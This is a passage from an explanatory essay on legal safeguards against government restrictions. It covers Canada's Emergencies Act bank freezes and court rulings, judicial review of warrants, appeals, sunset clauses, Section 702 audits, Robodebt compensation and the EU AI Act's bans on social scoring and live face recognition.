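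The fourth step, which weighs benefits against harms, is a closer call. The freezes affected a few hundred accounts for about a week, while the occupation made life intolerable for many residents. But some spouses lost access to money over a protest they had not joined, and people may now hesitate to donate to a lawful protest. The court found that the government had not shown that the benefits of the protest ban outweighed its harms.

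The appeal court did not apply these steps to the freezes themselves, because it held that the relevant right protects privacy, not property, and that a bank reveals nothing by freezing an account. Only the sharing of bank records failed the test. The trial judge, by contrast, had treated a freeze as a seizure in 2024.

In February 2023 a public inquiry, the Public Order Emergency Commission, had sided with the government, concluding that ministers had met the "very high threshold" for using the Act. The judge who led it, Paul Rouleau, added that the factual basis was not overwhelming and that reasonable people could disagree, according to CPAC's *The Commission's Report*. The Post Millennial's *Trudeau met threshold to invoke Emergencies Act, report concludes* reports that Rouleau found the freezes appropriate but wanted a clearer way for people to get their accounts back.

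Both the trial judge and the appeal court ruled that the declaration under the Emergencies Act was itself unlawful. The government says their reasoning would make the Act ineffective, according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). The Supreme Court agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the case.

### A purpose fixed in law

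The challengers won largely because of the Act's wording. Because the earlier War Measures Act had led to abuses, Parliament allowed a public order emergency only for a narrowly defined threat to security that existing laws could not handle. Canada's intelligence service had never assessed the protests as such a threat, and the head of the RCMP had written that police had not yet used all their tools. The appeal judges concluded that the protests "fell well short of a threat to national security", meadowlakeNOW reported.

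If the Act had required only a risk to "public safety", the government would probably have won. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) notes that common-law courts have usually deferred to governments that declare emergencies. Judges can hold a government to a precise definition. Russia's parliament removed the wording that made a security threat a condition for internet shutdowns, so a Russian judge would have few legal limits to apply even if the courts were independent.

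But the definition did not restrain Canada's ministers at the time, because they interpreted it broadly. The banks had frozen and released the accounts long before any court ruled, so the judgment serves mainly as a warning to the next government.

### A judge's approval beforehand

A judge who has to approve a restriction in advance can stop it before it does harm. Canadian courts acted quickly enough. An Ontario court ordered protesting truckers to silence their horns on 7 February, and four days later a court ordered an end to the blockade of the country's busiest border bridge. A finance official explained that provincial courts could freeze accounts under the criminal code but the federal government could not.

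Requiring a judge's approval helps only if the judge examines the request, and researchers have rarely checked whether judges do. UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026) counts four empirical studies of American search warrants in 45 years. The largest, *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), uses records from Utah's electronic warrant system, which logs when a judge opens and approves each application.

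De Figueiredo and colleagues found that judges approved over 93% of warrant applications on first submission and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, enough time to read about 750 words. Judges opened, read and approved one warrant in ten within a minute.

The approval rate alone proves little, because police who expect a careful judge may not submit weak applications. The US court that approves intelligence surveillance refused only 11 of about 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012, but its presiding judge told Congress that its questions had led to substantive changes in 24% of cases over three months in 2013. The review times in Utah are harder to explain by the strength of the applications. The state's judiciary says the study has inaccuracies and problems with its methods, according to KSL NewsRadio. A reviewer for Jotwell thinks other states probably have similar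 shortcomings.

A judge's approval of a warrant can easily become a formality. The judge hears only from the police and has other work waiting. A judge who refuses a warrant may be blamed if the suspect then hurts someone, while few people hear about a warrant that should have been refused. Courts could test for this by adding deliberately defective applications to the queue and counting how many are approved. Unlike refusal rates, this would directly measure the quality of the review.

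### Notice and appeal

People can appeal a restriction only if they know it exists and why it was imposed. Police can't warn suspects before tapping their phones, but they can tell them afterwards. US law generally requires notice within 90 days of the end of a criminal wiretap, although a judge can postpone it. Canada's order required no notice at any stage. A customer whose card stopped working had to guess why or ask the bank, and the bank might know only that the police had supplied the customer's name.

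Appeals do find mistakes when people can file them easily. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can challenge a platform's moderation decision in a few minutes, and platforms reversed about 30% of the decisions challenged. Challenging a government in court can take years, and by then the person may have permanently lost what the restriction took away. The trial ruling on Canada's bank account freezes came almost two years after the banks had lifted them, and the appeal ruling almost four. The timetable in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) allows written arguments until May 2027, so the final judgment will come more than five years after an order that lasted about eight days.

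The delay is worse when the restriction is still in force. In January 2005, police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, because her name was on the US no-fly list. An FBI agent had ticked the wrong boxes on a form. A judge did not order the government to correct its records until 2014, after a trial.

An appeal can also correct one case without changing the system. From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme used averaged income data to accuse welfare recipients of owing money. In 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal ruled several times that the method had no legal basis. The government did not challenge these rulings in court, where it could have received a binding judgment against it, and kept using the method on everyone else until late 2019. An appeals body needs the power to suspend a faulty method as well as reverse its results,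 and it should publish its rulings so that other people can rely on them.

### Powers that expire

Under a sunset clause, a power expires unless those who want to keep it win a vote. They usually do. The US Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Britain passed a temporary anti-terrorism law in 1974 and kept it, in successive versions, until a permanent one replaced it in 2000.

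Some powers do lapse. The government had used one of the two remaining Patriot Act provisions to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and that provision expired in 2020 when Congress failed to agree on a renewal. Canada's parliament voted in 2007 to let two anti-terrorism powers end, including one to arrest people preventively, but brought both back in 2013. These are well-known cases, not a full count of expiring powers, so the overall renewal rate could be different.

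Renewal is likely because the agency that uses the power also holds the evidence about it. The agency can describe the attacks it says it prevented, and a legislator who votes to end the power risks being blamed for the next attack. In 2026, EU lawmakers renewed the permission to scan private messages even though the Commission had been unable to say whether it was proportionate. A sunset clause would work better if the power could be renewed only after an independent body had published evidence of its results and mistakes.

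Very short periods seem to work better. A Canadian public order emergency ends after 30 days unless the government extends it, and both houses of parliament must vote on it well before then. Ministers ended the 2022 emergency after nine days, while the Senate was still debating it. They might have done so even without the short limit, because the streets were clear, but when a power lasts only weeks, there is less time to build up staff and suppliers who want to keep it.

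### Audits that lead to changes

An audit can find misuse that the affected people never learn about. Under a law known as Section 702, US agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, and the FBI can search the results for information about Americans. Government reviews found that FBI staff had made more than 278,000 improper searches. Some were about people arrested at protests in 2020, and one batch covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

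The FBI then changed its software so that staff had to opt in to searching this data, and required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in 2021 to about 119,000 in 2022 and 57,000 in 2023. One hacking investigation accounted for more than half of the 2021 total, so other searches fell by less than the totals did, but the drop was still large. The audits probably worked because the reviewers reported to a court that could refuse to reauthorise the programme.

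Auditors depend on the records they are given. They can check a search against a police file if the record includes a case number, but not if the only stated reason is "investigation", as in about a fifth of the Flock searches that EFF examined. Requiring staff to type a reason achieves little unless the software rejects uninformative entries and somebody compares a sample of searches with the underlying cases.

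### Paying for mistakes

Compensating people whom a system has wrongly restricted repairs some of the harm and gives the controller a reason to be careful. Lenders and banks currently bear little of the harm when they wrongly turn someone away.

Canada's emergency rules made freezing an account the safer choice for a bank in doubt. A bank could face prosecution for failing to freeze a protester's account, and the rules protected banks that complied from lawsuits. The Emergencies Act promises reasonable compensation for losses, but customers have to claim it from the government.

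Compensation can also come too late, and from the wrong people, to change anyone's behaviour. Australia agreed in 2020 to pay A$112 million in compensation for Robodebt, or about A$280 for each of roughly 400,000 people, on top of refunds. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. Taxpayers pay for this, not the officials who kept the scheme going. Agencies would have a stronger incentive to avoid mistakes if they automatically paid a fixed sum from their own budgets within days of a proven mistake. This would work better for simple losses, such as a missed flight, than for a lost job.

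### What the EU has banned

Lawmakers ban some uses of AI because those uses are too dangerous or have too little legitimate value. The EU's AI Act has banned several since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The ban on social scoring covers AI systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal traits. It applies if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. A city could not use an AI score based on traffic offences to refuse someone a flat. A lender can still score applicants on their repayment history, because that is related to the loan. China's court list of debtors would probably escape the ban too, since a clerk can put a debtor on a list without AI. This gap matters because simple rules were enough to decide whom the authorities in Xinjiang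 detained.

The other relevant ban stops police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to act against a specific and imminent threat to life or a real threat of a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. In each case, national law must allow the use, and a judge or independent authority must approve it beforehand. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete everything.

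These conditions combine most of the limits above, but they apply only to live identification. If police film a demonstration and run the faces through a database the next week, weaker rules for "high-risk" AI apply. The Act also exempts national security, much as Russia's biometric law does.

Hungary tested the Act's ban on live face recognition almost immediately. In March 2025 its parliament outlawed Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Attending a banned march is a minor offence, far less serious than those on the Act's list, so live use would be illegal. The Act's ban therefore applied only if checking photographs shortly after taking them counts as "live" use. Tens of thousands of people marched in Budapest that June anyway, and police said in July that they would not penalise the marchers.

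No fine under either ban seems to be on public record so far. Companies may be obeying, or nobody may be checking closely. Fines may also do little to deter police, because each country decides how far it can fine its own public bodies.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the amendment added two prohibitions. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* says they cover apps that create fake nude images and AI that produces child sexual abuse material, and began to apply on 2 December. The older bans remain, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment postponed many of the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028. Those duties include the safeguards for searching recorded faces, so this weaker protection will also arrive later. The amendment also gave the EU's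 AI Office a larger role in enforcement, though national authorities still have to supervise their own police.

A ban is easier to apply than a proportionality test because nobody has to weigh benefits against harms in each case, but it can be too rigid if a valuable use turns up later. Social scoring is a good candidate for a ban, since punishing people in one area of life for conduct in another rarely makes anybody safer. Live face recognition is a harder case because it could help find an abducted child, and if the law makes an exception for such searches, the cameras and software have to be in place beforehand.

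### When there is no time to ask

These procedures take time, and some harms happen too quickly to wait for them. If police learn that a suspect is about to pay for explosives, people could die while officers spend an hour finding a judge. Laws usually let officials act first in such cases, but officials must then justify the action soon afterwards, as under the AI Act's 24-hour rule.

In a hypothetical case, police want to freeze 100 accounts, ten of which belong to innocent people, and a judge needs a day to identify those ten. If the judge must decide first, no innocent person's account is frozen, but 90 dangerous accounts stay open for a day. If police act first, they stop all 90 immediately, but ten innocent people lose access to their money for a day. Accepting that harm is reasonable if the freeze prevents a bombing, but much less clearly so if it only ends a noisy protest a day sooner.

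Acting before getting a court's permission makes sense only when the restriction can be undone. A bank can unfreeze an account, but police can't unlearn what they read in a customer's records, and someone kept away from a march can't attend it later. Canada's order could have allowed immediate freezes but required a court's permission before banks sent records to the police.

The restriction also has to end automatically at the deadline. If a freeze continues until the customer appeals, delay favours the controller, and people without a lawyer may never get their money back. If it lapses after 48 hours unless a judge confirms it, the government has a reason to hurry.

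Four judges could have reviewed Canada's freezes in about a day, at half an hour for each of the 57 people and organisations the RCMP named. An emergency with thousands of suspects would need more judges or a longer deadline. Officials may also start to call routine cases urgent, so the reviewing court should publish how often they skip prior approval and how many of those cases it later rejects.
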